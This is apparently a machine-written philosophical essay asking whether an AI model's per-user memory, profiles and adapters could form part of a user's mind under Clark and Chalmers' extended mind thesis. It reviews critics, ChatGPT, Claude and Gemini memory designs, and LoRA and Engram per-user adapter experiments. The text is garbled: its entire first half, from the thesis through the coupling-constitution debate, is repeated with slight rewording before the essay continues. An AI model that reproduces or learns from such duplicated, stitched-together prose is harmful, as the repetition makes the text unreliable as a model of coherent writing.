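# Per-user memory and personalization in shared AI models as a possible part of the user's mind

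## The extended mind thesis and the claim to be judged

The extended mind thesis is the view that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind if they play the right role in that person's thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the thesis its best-known form in *The extended mind* (1998), with a paper notebook as their main example. Philosophers have not settled it. A review twenty years later, *The Extended Mind: State of the Question*, describes three successive waves of theory and continuing new objections.

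AI assistants complicate the question because they combine a part shared by all users with a part specific to each user. The shared part is the base model, a trained network whose weights (the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output) are the same for its millions of users. The user-specific part is the material that the provider, the company that runs the model, usually keeps separately for each user. It can include custom instructions (standing text that the user writes), saved memories (short stored statements about the user), a synthesised profile that the provider's software compiles from many conversations, the stored chats themselves, and sometimes an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained for that user). After a year of daily use, this record may hold a woman's allergies, her colleagues' names, the state of her unfinished projects and her punctuation preferences.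 The claim to be judged is that such a record could be part of her mind even though the model that uses it is not.

### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with thinking as an activity. A Tetris player deciding whether a falling shape will fit a slot can turn the shape in her imagination or press a button to turn it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showing that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination, but about 100 on the screen, plus about 200 to select the button. Players press the button to find out whether the shape fits as well as to put it in place. If a player had a neural implant that turned the shape at the computer's speed, most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that the button and screen do the same job, and that the only reason to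 treat them differently is that they are outside the skull. Whether that matters is the point in dispute.

This argument rests on a general rule, the parity principle: if a part of the world functions as a process that we would readily call cognitive if it happened inside the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. Chalmers later interpreted the principle more cautiously in his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008). On this reading, playing the same causal role as something mental creates only a presumption that a thing is mental, and an opponent can defeat that presumption by finding a relevant difference other than its being outside the head.

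The Tetris case involves an extended process that lasts only while the player is playing. Beliefs persist even when people aren't thinking about them, so people still believe that Paris is in France while they sleep. Philosophers call a belief occurrent when it is consciously in mind, and standing (or dispositional) when the person merely has it available. Clark and Chalmers concede that someone could accept everything they say about Tetris and still hold that beliefs are all in the brain. They therefore need a second argument, which they make through a story about two museum-goers.

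Clark and Chalmers compare two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this before she recalled it, because the belief was in her memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the entry does for him what the stored memory does for Inga. They reject the alternative description, that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, because it would add a clause about the notebook to every explanation of his daily conduct. They consider that clause as unnecessary as one about Inga's confidence in her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the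 skin inwards but who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and on their account his belief differs from Otto's even though nothing inside his body accounts for the difference.

Otto's case is therefore an extended state: a belief that exists, partly outside the body, even while nobody is using it. A person who drafts a contract with an AI assistant is engaged, at most, in an extended process, while a saved memory that sits on a server overnight is a candidate for an extended state. The claim about user-specific memory is mainly about extended states. *Two versions of the extended mind thesis* separates the idea that the physical basis of the mind can lie outside the body from a different idea, which concerns only standing states and depends on what such states are. Someone can accept extended processes but reject extended states, as Mark Rowlands does; he defends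 extended processes in *The New Science of the Mind* (2010). According to Robert Rupert's review of the book, Rowlands holds that an external object has cognitive status only while a subject is actively extracting information from it. On that view, a saved memory has no mental status between conversations.

### The four conditions

Plenty of things influence what people do without being parts of their minds, so Clark and Chalmers list the features of Otto's case that make it a good one. These are the reliance and endorsement conditions:

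1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life. Where its information would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
2. The information is directly available to him without difficulty.
3. When he retrieves the information, he automatically endorses it.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers ask only that the information be available in most of the situations where Otto needs it. He cannot use his notebook in the shower or read it in the dark, but Inga cannot consult her memory while she is asleep, and a surgeon might tamper with her brain. An assistant that goes offline for an hour would still meet this standard. Habitual use is the more demanding requirement. Clark and Chalmers say that the contents of a Filofax, a paper organiser, count less clearly as beliefs if the owner often acts without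 opening it, or answers "I don't know" to questions whose answers are in it. The Internet as a whole probably fails several of the conditions for most people, while certain files on one's own computer may pass. They also accept that some cases in between have no definite answer.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, critics of the thesis, quote a later formulation of Clark's automatic endorsement condition. It requires that a person find the retrieved information about as trustworthy as a clear recollection, and not usually scrutinize it as she would another person's opinion. A user who double-checks what her assistant has stored about her does not meet this condition. The condition is probably not strictly necessary, though. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes an imaginary man, Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees a face,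 although they are always right. His recollections do not meet the condition, but they are presumably still part of his mind.

Clark and Chalmers themselves doubt the fourth condition, past endorsement. They call its status arguable, since a person might perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having endorsed them. In a footnote they observe that the condition makes a belief depend partly on its history, and they leave open whether to drop the historical element or keep it so long as belief depends mainly on present features. A later list by Clark, quoted by Adams and Aizawa, has only three conditions and omits past endorsement. The condition hardly matters for Otto's notebook, because he writes every entry himself, but it may decide the case for an assistant. Software can save a memory without any request from the user and compile a profile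 that she has never read. The fourth condition excludes such material, which might otherwise qualify if she relies on it enough.

Other philosophers find the four conditions too lax. Åsa Wikforss argues that the role beliefs play in everyday psychological explanation is much more demanding than these conditions, and that this stricter requirement separates a subject's own beliefs from other information within her reach. If she is right, the conditions are at best necessary, so an assistant could meet all four without its memory being part of the user's mind. Failing them is more informative, especially failing on use, access and trust together, because Clark and Chalmers say these features "certainly play a crucial role".

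### Coupling and being a part

Adams and Aizawa think the argument goes wrong before it reaches any list of conditions. They open with a joke about a pencil that thought two and two made four because it was coupled to a mathematician. They argue that a causal connection between two things, however close and dependable, does not make one part of the other. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle trigger its contraction but are not part of the muscle. In the same way, Otto's constant and trusting use of a notebook shows only that his mind interacts with it. They call the mistaken inference the coupling-constitution fallacy.

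In their view, whether something is part of a mind depends on its own nature. They want a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what distinguishes cognitive processes from all others, though they admit that psychology has no established one. They propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve nonderived content, which is content whose meaning does not depend on convention. Ink marks in a notebook mean something only because English speakers use words in a certain way, whereas thoughts, they hold, do not get their meaning like that. They present this as a finding about the actual world, not as a conceptual truth. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, likewise reports that they accept extended cognition as a logical possibility.

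In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that nobody claimed that a pencil thinks. A single neuron in the visual cortex does not think either, but it is still part of a system that does. Coupling was meant to explain when an object becomes part of a larger cognitive system, and only the special sort of coupling that the conditions describe was meant to count. As for content, Clark argues that a whole can need a property that some of its parts lack. He imagines Martians whose brains store exact images of pages they have seen, which they can call up and read later. These images are conventional writing, like Otto's notes, yet few people would deny that they belong to the Martians' memory. Clark thinks only a prejudice about skin and skull stops people from saying the same of the notebook.

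This reply seems to me sufficient against the charge of a plain fallacy, but it leaves the conditions with all the weight to carry.

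## The extended mind thesis and the claim to be judged

The extended mind thesis is the view that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind if they play the right role in that person's thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the thesis its best-known form in *The extended mind* (1998), with a paper notebook as their main example. Philosophers have not settled whether it is true. *The Extended Mind: State of the Question*, a review of the debate twenty years later, describes three successive waves of theory and continuing new objections.

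AI assistants complicate the question because they combine a part that all users share with a part specific to each user. Millions of people use the same base model, a trained network whose weights (the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output) are the same for everyone. The provider, the company that runs the model, usually also keeps some material for each user separately. This user-specific part can include custom instructions, which are standing text the user writes; saved memories, which are short statements about the user; a synthesised profile, which the provider's software compiles from many conversations; the stored chats themselves; and sometimes an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for that user. After a year of daily use, it may hold a woman's allergies, her colleagues' names, the state of her unfinished projects and her punctuation preferences.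 The claim at issue is that such a record could be part of her mind even though the base model that works with it is not.

### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with thinking as an activity. A Tetris player deciding whether a falling shape will fit a slot can turn the shape in her imagination or press a button to turn it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showing that a quarter turn on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while the same turn in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players also press the button to find out whether the shape fits, not only to put it in place. If a player had a neural implant that turned the shape at the computer's speed, they argue, her use of it would clearly count as thinking. The button and screen do the same job, and the only ground for treating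 them differently is that they are outside the skull, but whether that matters is the point in dispute.

The general rule behind this argument is the parity principle. A part of the world is part of a cognitive process if it functions as a process that we would readily call cognitive if it happened inside the head. Chalmers later gave the principle a more cautious reading in his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008). He argued that having the same causal role as something mental creates only a presumption that a thing is mental, which an opponent can defeat by finding a relevant difference other than whether it is inside or outside the head.

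The extended process in the Tetris case lasts only while the player is playing, but people go on believing that Paris is in France even while they sleep or think about lunch. Philosophers call a belief occurrent when it is consciously in mind, and standing (or dispositional) when the person merely has it available. Clark and Chalmers concede that someone could accept everything they say about Tetris and still hold that beliefs are all in the brain, so they need a second argument, which they make through the story of two museum-goers.

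Clark and Chalmers imagine two people, Inga and Otto, who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this even before she recalled it, because the belief was stored in her memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, in which he writes down what he learns. He looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook entry does for him what the stored memory does for Inga. They reject the alternative description, that he believed only that the address was in his notebook, because it adds an unnecessary step to every explanation of what he does, as would explaining Inga's actions by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin whose body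 is identical to Otto's but who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake, and so walks there instead. On their account, the twin's belief differs from Otto's, although nothing inside their bodies explains the difference.

Otto therefore has an extended state, a belief that exists partly outside his body even while nobody is using it. A person who drafts a contract with an AI assistant is engaged, at most, in an extended process, whereas a saved memory that sits on a server overnight could be an extended state. The claim about user-specific memory is mainly about extended states.

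Someone can accept extended processes and reject extended states. *Two versions of the extended mind thesis* separates the idea that the physical basis of the mind can lie outside the body from a different idea, which concerns only standing states and depends on what such states are. Mark Rowlands defends extended processes in *The New Science of the Mind* (2010), but according to Robert Rupert's review of the book, Rowlands holds that an external object has cognitive status only while a subject is actively extracting information from it. On that view, a saved memory has no mental status between conversations.

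### The four conditions

Plenty of things influence what people do without being parts of their minds, so Clark and Chalmers list the features of Otto's case that make it a good one. These are the reliance and endorsement conditions:

1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life. Where its information would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
2. The information is directly available to him without difficulty.
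3. When he retrieves the information, he automatically endorses it.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers require only that the information be available in most of the situations where Otto needs it. He showers without his notebook and cannot read it in the dark, but Inga cannot consult her memory while she is asleep either, and a surgeon might tamper with her brain. An assistant that goes offline for an hour would meet this standard. The condition of habitual use is harder to meet. Clark and Chalmers say the contents of a Filofax, a paper organiser, count less clearly as beliefs if the owner often acts without opening it, or says "I don't know" when the answer is in it. The Internet as a whole probably fails several of the conditions for most people, while certain files on one's own computer may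 pass. They also accept that some intermediate cases may have no definite answer.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, two of the thesis's most persistent critics, cite a later version of Clark's automatic endorsement condition in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. Under this version, the person should find the retrieved information about as trustworthy as a clear recollection and should not usually scrutinize it as she would another person's opinion. A user who double-checks what her assistant has stored does not meet this condition. It is doubtful, though, that the condition is strictly necessary. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes a man named Dotto who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees a face, although they are always right. He does not endorse his recollections, but they are presumably still part of his mind.

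Clark and Chalmers call the status of the fourth condition, past endorsement, arguable, since a person might perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having endorsed them. They observe in a footnote that the condition makes a belief depend partly on its history, and they leave open whether to drop the historical element or keep it as long as belief depends mainly on present features. Clark's later list has only three conditions and omits past endorsement. The condition hardly matters for a notebook, because Otto writes every entry himself. It may decide the case for an assistant, because software can save a memory without any request from the user and compile a profile that she has never read. Such material cannot qualify if past endorsement is necessary. Otherwise it might, provided she relies on it enough.

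Other philosophers think the four conditions are too lax. Åsa Wikforss argues that a state must meet a much stricter requirement to play the role of a belief in everyday psychology, and that this requirement separates a subject's own beliefs from other information. If Wikforss is right, a saved memory could meet all four conditions and still not be a belief. Clearly failing the conditions on use, access and trust would still count heavily against it, since Clark and Chalmers say these features "certainly play a crucial role".

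### Coupling and being a part

Adams and Aizawa think the argument goes wrong before it reaches any list of conditions. They open with a joke about a pencil that thought two and two made four because it was coupled to a mathematician. They argue that a causal connection between two things, however close and dependable, does not make one part of the other. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle trigger its contraction but are not part of the muscle. In the same way, Otto's constant and trusting use of a notebook shows only that his mind interacts with it. They call the mistaken inference the coupling-constitution fallacy.

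In their view, something is part of a mind because of its own nature. They want a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what distinguishes cognitive processes from all others, though they admit that psychology has no established one. They propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve nonderived content, which is meaning that does not depend on anybody's convention. Ink marks in a notebook mean something only because English speakers use words in a certain way. Thoughts, they hold, do not get their meaning like that. They present this as a finding about the actual world, and Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that they accept extended cognition as a logical possibility.

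In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answers that nobody claimed that a pencil thinks. A single neuron in the visual cortex does not think either, yet it is part of a system that does. The appeal to coupling explains when an object becomes part of a larger cognitive system, and only the sort of coupling that the conditions describe has that effect. On content, Clark replies that a whole can need a property that some of its parts lack. He imagines Martians whose brains store exact images of text they have seen, which they can call up and read later. The stored images are conventional writing, like Otto's notes. Clark argues that they surely belong to the Martians' memory, and that only a prejudice about skin and skull keeps us from saying the same about the notebook.

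The reply answers the charge of a plain fallacy, but the argument then depends entirely on the conditions. If they describe the wrong sort of coupling, Otto's notebook is only a tool. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher take roughly this position in *Cognitive Spread*. They find no such fallacy in the main argument, but they also require that the system as a whole take responsibility for its meaningful activity.

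Part of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is also out of date. They cite language and face recognition as things that brains can do and consumer electronics cannot, and they take this as a sign that the two process information on different principles. Ordinary phones now do both. The principles may still differ, so a weaker form of the argument remains, but it is weaker only when applied to the base model. A text file of saved memories processes nothing by itself, and its words have only conventional meaning. Anyone who sides with Adams and Aizawa will therefore find the file a poorer candidate for a part of the mind than the shared network, which is the reverse of the claim at issue.

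### Gertler's narrower mind

Brie Gertler accepts more of the argument, which she sets out in steps in *The Narrow Mind*. The records in Otto's notebook play the same causal role as standing beliefs in his brain, and those beliefs are mental states of his. Anything that plays the same causal role as one of his mental states is itself one of his mental states. So the records are mental states of his, and the notebook is part of his mind. Gertler agrees that this conclusion follows from the premises but thinks its consequences are unacceptable. She therefore rejects a premise almost everyone takes for granted, that standing beliefs are mental in the sense that defines a self. In *Overextending the mind?*, Gertler (2007) concludes that only occurrent attitudes and experiences make up the mind.

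One of her reasons is that the notebook affects Otto's walk, and so helps explain it, only through the conscious belief he forms on reading it. If his twin misread "51st" as "53rd", the twin would walk to 53rd Street. Another reason comes from an imagined case in which a demon controls the conscious beliefs of a woman named Elsa. With a little adjustment, the demon meets all four conditions and so would be part of Elsa's mind, although she would surely regard it as an outside force.

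Her remaining case is the closest to a shared AI model. Otto has a twin brother, Ingo, with the same illness, and the two keep a single notebook that each trusts completely. Its entries would then be numerically the same beliefs in two minds, and neither man would have any special access to his own. Gertler adds that any number of people could share the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers foresaw a position like this and object that it would shrink the self to "a mere bundle of occurrent states" and so threaten a person's continuity over time. Gertler replies that the cars from a factory form a unified class because one factory made them, and the factory need not be a car. A lasting organism could likewise unify a series of conscious states without being part of the mind. On explanation, Chalmers offers a compromise in his foreword to Clark's book. If someone asks why Otto reached for his notebook,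 the natural answer is that he did not know the address. If someone asks why he walked north, his belief about the museum explains it as well as Inga's belief explains her walk. So whether Otto has the belief may depend on what one is trying to explain.

If Gertler is right, no AI assistant's saved memory is part of its user's mind. It also follows that a woman's knowledge of her own birthday is not part of her mind while she is thinking about something else. Few people will accept that, and those who do can still ask whether a saved memory is related to its user in the same way as her own unrecalled memories are.

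### The exact claim

The claim is that the user-specific part of an AI assistant can belong to its user's mind and the base model cannot. To show that the user-specific part can, it is enough to find one workable arrangement in which the stored material meets the conditions. It is much harder to show that the base model cannot, because that has to hold for every arrangement. Clark's recent writing on generative AI bears on the claim about the base model.

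Gertler's twins example suggests why someone would want the second half of the claim, which excludes the base model from the user's mind. If millions of people rely on one model, and reliance is enough to make it part of each person's mind, then millions of minds overlap. But Clark and Chalmers do not think that being shared prevents something from being part of a mind. They allow that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about his favourite meals, and that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. A defender of the claim therefore needs a better reason for excluding the base model than the number of people who use it.

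Ownership might be that reason, since the stored memories are the user's "own" and the model is not. The word has at least three senses here. A user may have legal title to the data or legal rights over it, such as a right to obtain a copy. She may have practical control, meaning she can read, change, move or delete the material and keep others from doing so. Or the material may belong to her as a thinker, in the way her memories are hers and not her neighbour's.

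Owning or controlling a thing is different from having it as part of one's mind. The customer does not own the waiter and has little control over him. A man may own a diary and keep it in a locked drawer but never open it, so it plays no part in his thinking. A clinic could own Otto's notebook without changing what it does for him.

Rowlands discusses what makes a process belong to a thinker. On Rupert's account of the book, a process counts as cognitive if it processes information, has the function of making new information available, does this by producing a representation in a subject, and belongs to that subject. It belongs to her if it helps determine what her thoughts are about. Rupert objects that this includes far too much, since light from Jupiter helps determine what an astronomer is thinking about. He prefers to identify the thinker with an integrated cognitive system that persists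 over time, which in humans lies mostly inside the skin. A contract with a provider does not make anything part of anyone's mind on either account.

The claim is that the memory belongs to the user as a thinker, but legal ownership and control still matter indirectly. A user without control may lose the steady access on which the conditions depend. A legal right may protect that access, but it may also fail to, for example if it gives the user a copy of the data that no other assistant can use. Clark and Chalmers also suggest that, if their thesis is true, interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person.

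The first step in judging a particular assistant is to separate the material stored for one user from the machinery that serves everybody. The second is to ask whether that separation holds, since notes that only the shared model can use may not be separable from it in the way the claim requires. The third is to check the conditions, which concern whether the user or the model reads the stored material, who decides when to retrieve it, who wrote it, and whether the user ever endorsed it.

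The remaining questions hardly arise for a paper notebook that its owner carries in his pocket. What can the user move to another model, and does it work the same way there? What can the provider delete, or keep against the user's wishes? Who else can edit the memory? Clark and Chalmers raised the last question about Otto, asking whether he believes an entry that someone has tampered with, and they left it open.

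## Separating the user-specific part from the shared model

Ruth, an invented user, has talked to one AI assistant almost every day for a year. Four parts of it are specific to her. She wrote a custom instruction: "Keep answers short and give weights in grams." She asked the assistant to remember that she is allergic to walnuts, and this is now a saved memory. After months of conversations about her job, the provider's software wrote in her synthesised profile that she "doubts her career choices", a line she has never read. An adapter trained on her sent emails makes the assistant's drafts sound like her.

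Both Ruth and the assistant are imaginary, and no major consumer product appears to offer all four items. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini store material like the first three, while adapters for individual users come from research.

### From message to reply

Ruth types, "What should I bake for my team on Friday?" Before the base model computes anything, the provider's ordinary software builds a longer text around her question. It usually starts with the provider's instructions, which set the assistant's tone and limits and are much the same for every user. Ruth's custom instruction, her saved memories and some or all of her synthesised profile come next. In a step called retrieval, the software may also search her stored chats, find that in March she mentioned a colleague who doesn't eat eggs, and copy that passage into the text. The current conversation follows,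 with her question at the end. Products differ in the order of these pieces, and they leave some out when they don't seem relevant.

The base model receives all this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its weights turn the sequence into a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The allergy affects the recipe because the words "allergic to walnuts" are in the input, just as they would be if Ruth had typed them again. The weights stay the same. The next message they process may come from a stranger, with his own instructions and memories, and nothing about Ruth carries over.

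The assistant carries information between Ruth's conversations as stored text, which the software fetches again. The software cannot fetch everything, because a model accepts only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. According to Android Authority's *Gemini can now remember your life, not just answer questions* (2026), the context window of Google's Gemini 3 holds a million tokens, which is still too small for a whole inbox or photo library. Google's software therefore selects the items most relevant to the question, which Google calls context packing. An assistant probably doesn't use most of what it stores about a heavy user like Ruth in any given reply.

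The pieces of a request compare as follows:

| Piece | For one user only? | Where it is | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's instructions | No | Provider's systems | Usually nothing in the chat itself |
| Custom instructions | Yes | Account settings | All of it |
| Saved memories | Yes | A list or set of files, separate from the chats | Every entry |
| Synthesised profile | Yes | A record that the provider's software maintains | Sometimes all of it, sometimes only a summary |
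| Stored chats | Yes | Chat history | The chats, but not always which passages the software used |
| Adapter, if there is one | Yes | A separate file of weights | At most the file, whose numbers mean nothing to a reader |
| Base model | No | Provider's servers | Nothing, unless the provider publishes the weights |

Some assistants also use email accounts, photos and files that the user connects. This material is specific to her too, but it is usually stored in another service and would exist without the assistant.

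### ChatGPT: from a list to Dreaming

ChatGPT's memory has had three designs since 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced the latest in June 2026 and also describes the first two. From April 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories. It added to the list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Entries also became outdated, so ChatGPT might still list the trip as upcoming long after the user had come home.

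In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that went through past chats and picked out useful information the user had never asked ChatGPT to remember. It supplemented the list of saved memories but, according to OpenAI, was never good enough to replace it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, because ChatGPT does not remember every detail of past chats.

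The 2026 version, which OpenAI calls Dreaming V3 in its comparison of the three designs, no longer needs the list beside it. It synthesises a profile from many conversations and keeps revising it. After the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and the user doesn't have to ask for either sentence. Users who have the option can switch back to the list. OpenAI released this version first to paying users in the United States and planned to extend it to free accounts over the following weeks, after cutting the computing power needed to serve them by a factor of about five.

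OpenAI tested the three designs on prompts that a model can answer well only if it has the right information about the user. In one example, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", having described the camera in an earlier chat. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that between 2025 and 2026, recall of facts rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent, adherence to preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, and accuracy as time passes from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent. Although OpenAI was testing its own product, the new system still failed about one factual prompt in six and one time-sensitive prompt in four, which is a poor record for a system meant to work like a person's own memory.

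Ruth could open a page called the memory summary and correct what she found there. But according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary is an overview and may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable. ChatGPT can also list the sources behind a reply, such as a chat, saved memory, file or email, but this list may be incomplete too. "Doubts her career choices" could therefore influence the advice Ruth gets about a job offer without appearing in either place. With the saved-memory list of 2024, she could have read every entry.

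### Claude: topic files

In September 2025, Anthropic introduced a memory summary for business accounts, which the software compiled from the user's chats and updated every 24 hours. The programmer Simon Willison thought it looked much more like OpenAI's design than Claude's existing memory feature did. Some Enterprise customers still have that version, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

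Most users now have a newer memory system, which Anthropic announced in August 2026 in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. While the user chats, the software writes short files, each on a single topic. If she mentions that a deadline has moved to September, her next conversation starts from the new date. She can also ask Claude to remember something specific. Each project (a workspace for related chats) has its own separate memory.

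Anthropic says that everything Claude remembers is in files in the settings, and that users can read, edit or delete any of them. That is a stronger promise than OpenAI makes with its summary. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call, a step in which the model sends a query to other software. Ruth would see the search and links to the original chats.

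Ruth's allergy would not be in Claude's memory by default, though. Anthropic treats health as a sensitive topic, along with religious beliefs, politics and several others, and Claude saves nothing on these topics unless the user turns on a setting. Anthropic's example of a reason to turn it on is a gluten allergy that should affect weekly meal plans. If Ruth turned it on, she would see a notice each time Claude saved something sensitive, but Claude would not save sensitive things she had said earlier. It is unclear whether "doubts her career choices" would count as sensitive, because Anthropic's list doesn't mention career doubts and Anthropic says Claude remembers a user's role and professional context.

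### Gemini: saved information and connected apps

Users can write short statements for Gemini to keep, or ask Gemini to save them during a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don't own a car" as an example. When Gemini uses a saved statement, the reply usually carries the label "Your saved info", but Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong.

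The more ambitious feature is Personal Intelligence, which Google introduced in January 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States. It combines a user's chats with her Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube data if she connects those services. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini determines for each question whether her custom instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. The beta is available in most of the world but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. Gemini can still remember British users' past chats, and according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, this memory is on by default.

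A user's connected data can lead to wrong conclusions about her. In Google's own example, Gemini mistakes a supportive parent for a golf lover. Until recently, users had no easy way to see such conclusions in one place. In *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, Keverenge (2026) reported in November that Google was rolling out a page that sorts what Gemini remembers into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit or remove details and view a history of changes. Officially, the page is for adult subscribers in the United States who use Gemini in English, but Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere.

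### How separate the two parts are

All three companies describe the user-specific part as information that their software gives to the model, and all three let users chat without it. Google is introducing a switch that turns Personal Intelligence off for a single chat, and says that Gemini then does not personalise the chat from past chats, instructions or connected apps. ChatGPT offers an unpersonalised temporary chat, although OpenAI reserves the right to use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations. In such a chat, the model that usually draws on a year of background about Ruth answers her more or less as it would answer a stranger. The user-specific part can therefore be separated from the shared model in both storage and use, which is the minimum that the claim about Ruth's mind requires.

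The user-specific part and the shared model are less separate in origin. OpenAI describes dreaming as a way for ChatGPT to curate memories, so the words "doubts her career choices" would come from a model that serves everyone. Ruth supplied the conversations, but the shared model produced the interpretation. She wrote every word of her custom instruction herself.

### Adapters

A provider can also train personal information into the model's weights. Retraining the whole base model for Ruth would work in principle, but the provider would need a full copy of the network for each user. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes fewer resources because it trains only a small correction and leaves the original weights unchanged.

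A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns turns a list x of 4,096 numbers into a new list of the same length, Wx. Ordinary retraining could change all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers in W.

LoRA freezes W and trains two much thinner matrices. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added together:

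W becomes W + BA, and the output becomes Wx + BAx.

A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to eight, and B expands those eight back to 4,096. The correction can therefore change the output in only eight independent directions, which is what "low rank" means. Each thin matrix has 32,768 entries, so the adapter has 65,536 trained values, or 1/256 (0.39 per cent) of the number in the original matrix. For a square matrix of width d, the share at rank r is 2r/d, so doubling the rank doubles the size of the adapter.

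Real networks have many such matrices. If the developers adapt two of them in each of 32 layers, they train 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 values. At two bytes per value, the adapter takes up about 8.4 megabytes, roughly the size of a few photographs. A provider could store one for every user and load Ruth's alongside the shared weights whenever she writes.

To train the adapter, the developers would run the model on Ruth's emails and adjust A and B until it predicted her wording better. The model would then produce her usual greetings and short sentences without any emails in the input. Ruth can read and correct the sentence about her walnut allergy, but the adapter contains no readable entry for her short sentences. The adapter is also hard to use with any other model because it consists of adjustments to one particular W.

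Anyone who has both the adapter and the shared model can also merge them by adding BA to W and saving the result, a full-size matrix with Ruth's correction mixed into it. If the provider keeps A and B in their own file, the user-specific part stays removable.

### Experiments with one adapter per user

Researchers have built adapters for individual users for several years, including Tan and colleagues in 2024, and other groups have trained adapters for single documents in a similar way. According to *User as Engram* (Li, 2026), a recurring problem is that the model can repeat the facts an adapter has learned but doesn't reliably answer questions that require reasoning from them.

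Li, who works at the company Pine AI, attributes this to the adapter having to both store the user's private facts and supply the skill of using them, which could be the same for everybody. A LoRA adapter is also used in every computation, whatever the subject. In a test with 20 invented users and a model of 1.22 billion parameters, adding a user's adapter more than tripled the model's prediction error on text unrelated to that user.

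Li's alternative starts from Engram, a network design that Cheng and colleagues published in 2026. An Engram model is mostly an ordinary language model, but it also has a large memory table. At each point in a text, a fixed rule converts the last few tokens into addresses in the table. The model looks up the rows at those addresses, and a learned gate determines how much they affect the next word. To store Ruth's allergy, the system would write new values into the roughly 16 rows addressed by the end of a phrase like "Ruth is allergic to", so that "walnuts" becomes a likely continuation. When Li stored 16 facts this way, the network's internal values did not change at any position outside the trigger phrase.

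The server keeps each user's rows in a separate store. When Ruth sends a message, the server writes her rows into the table, runs the model and then restores the original rows, so her facts are never in the table during another user's request. A hundred facts take about 88 kilobytes, while the LoRA adapter in Li's comparison takes 14.2 megabytes. All users share one additional adapter, which Li trained on ten other invented users to reason from facts.

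When asked directly, this combination recalled 100 per cent of the test users' facts, and separate LoRA adapters recalled 99 per cent. On indirect questions, averaged over three runs, the combination answered 41 per cent and the separate adapters 7 per cent. A LoRA adapter raised the error on unrelated text about 33,000 times as much as the user's rows alone did. (The experiment measured prediction error, although the paper's abstract presents this figure as a smaller "memory footprint".) The shared reasoning adapter also raised the error, about a fifth as much as a per-user adapter did.

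These results deserve somewhat less weight because the models were small and had no training in following instructions. The harm to reasoning largely disappeared when Li put per-user adapters on four stronger models with that training. The adapters improved those models' average score on indirect questions, and at most a fifth of users did worse than before.

Li also reports that the new design outperforms retrieval with a larger model once the retrieval store holds more than about 100 facts. But the extra facts in that store belonged to other users, while the Engram table held only the test user's own 34. A product that searched only Ruth's memories would not have this problem. The table also does poorly with many facts. When Li stored 1,000 for one user, the model's first choice was right only 35 per cent of the time.

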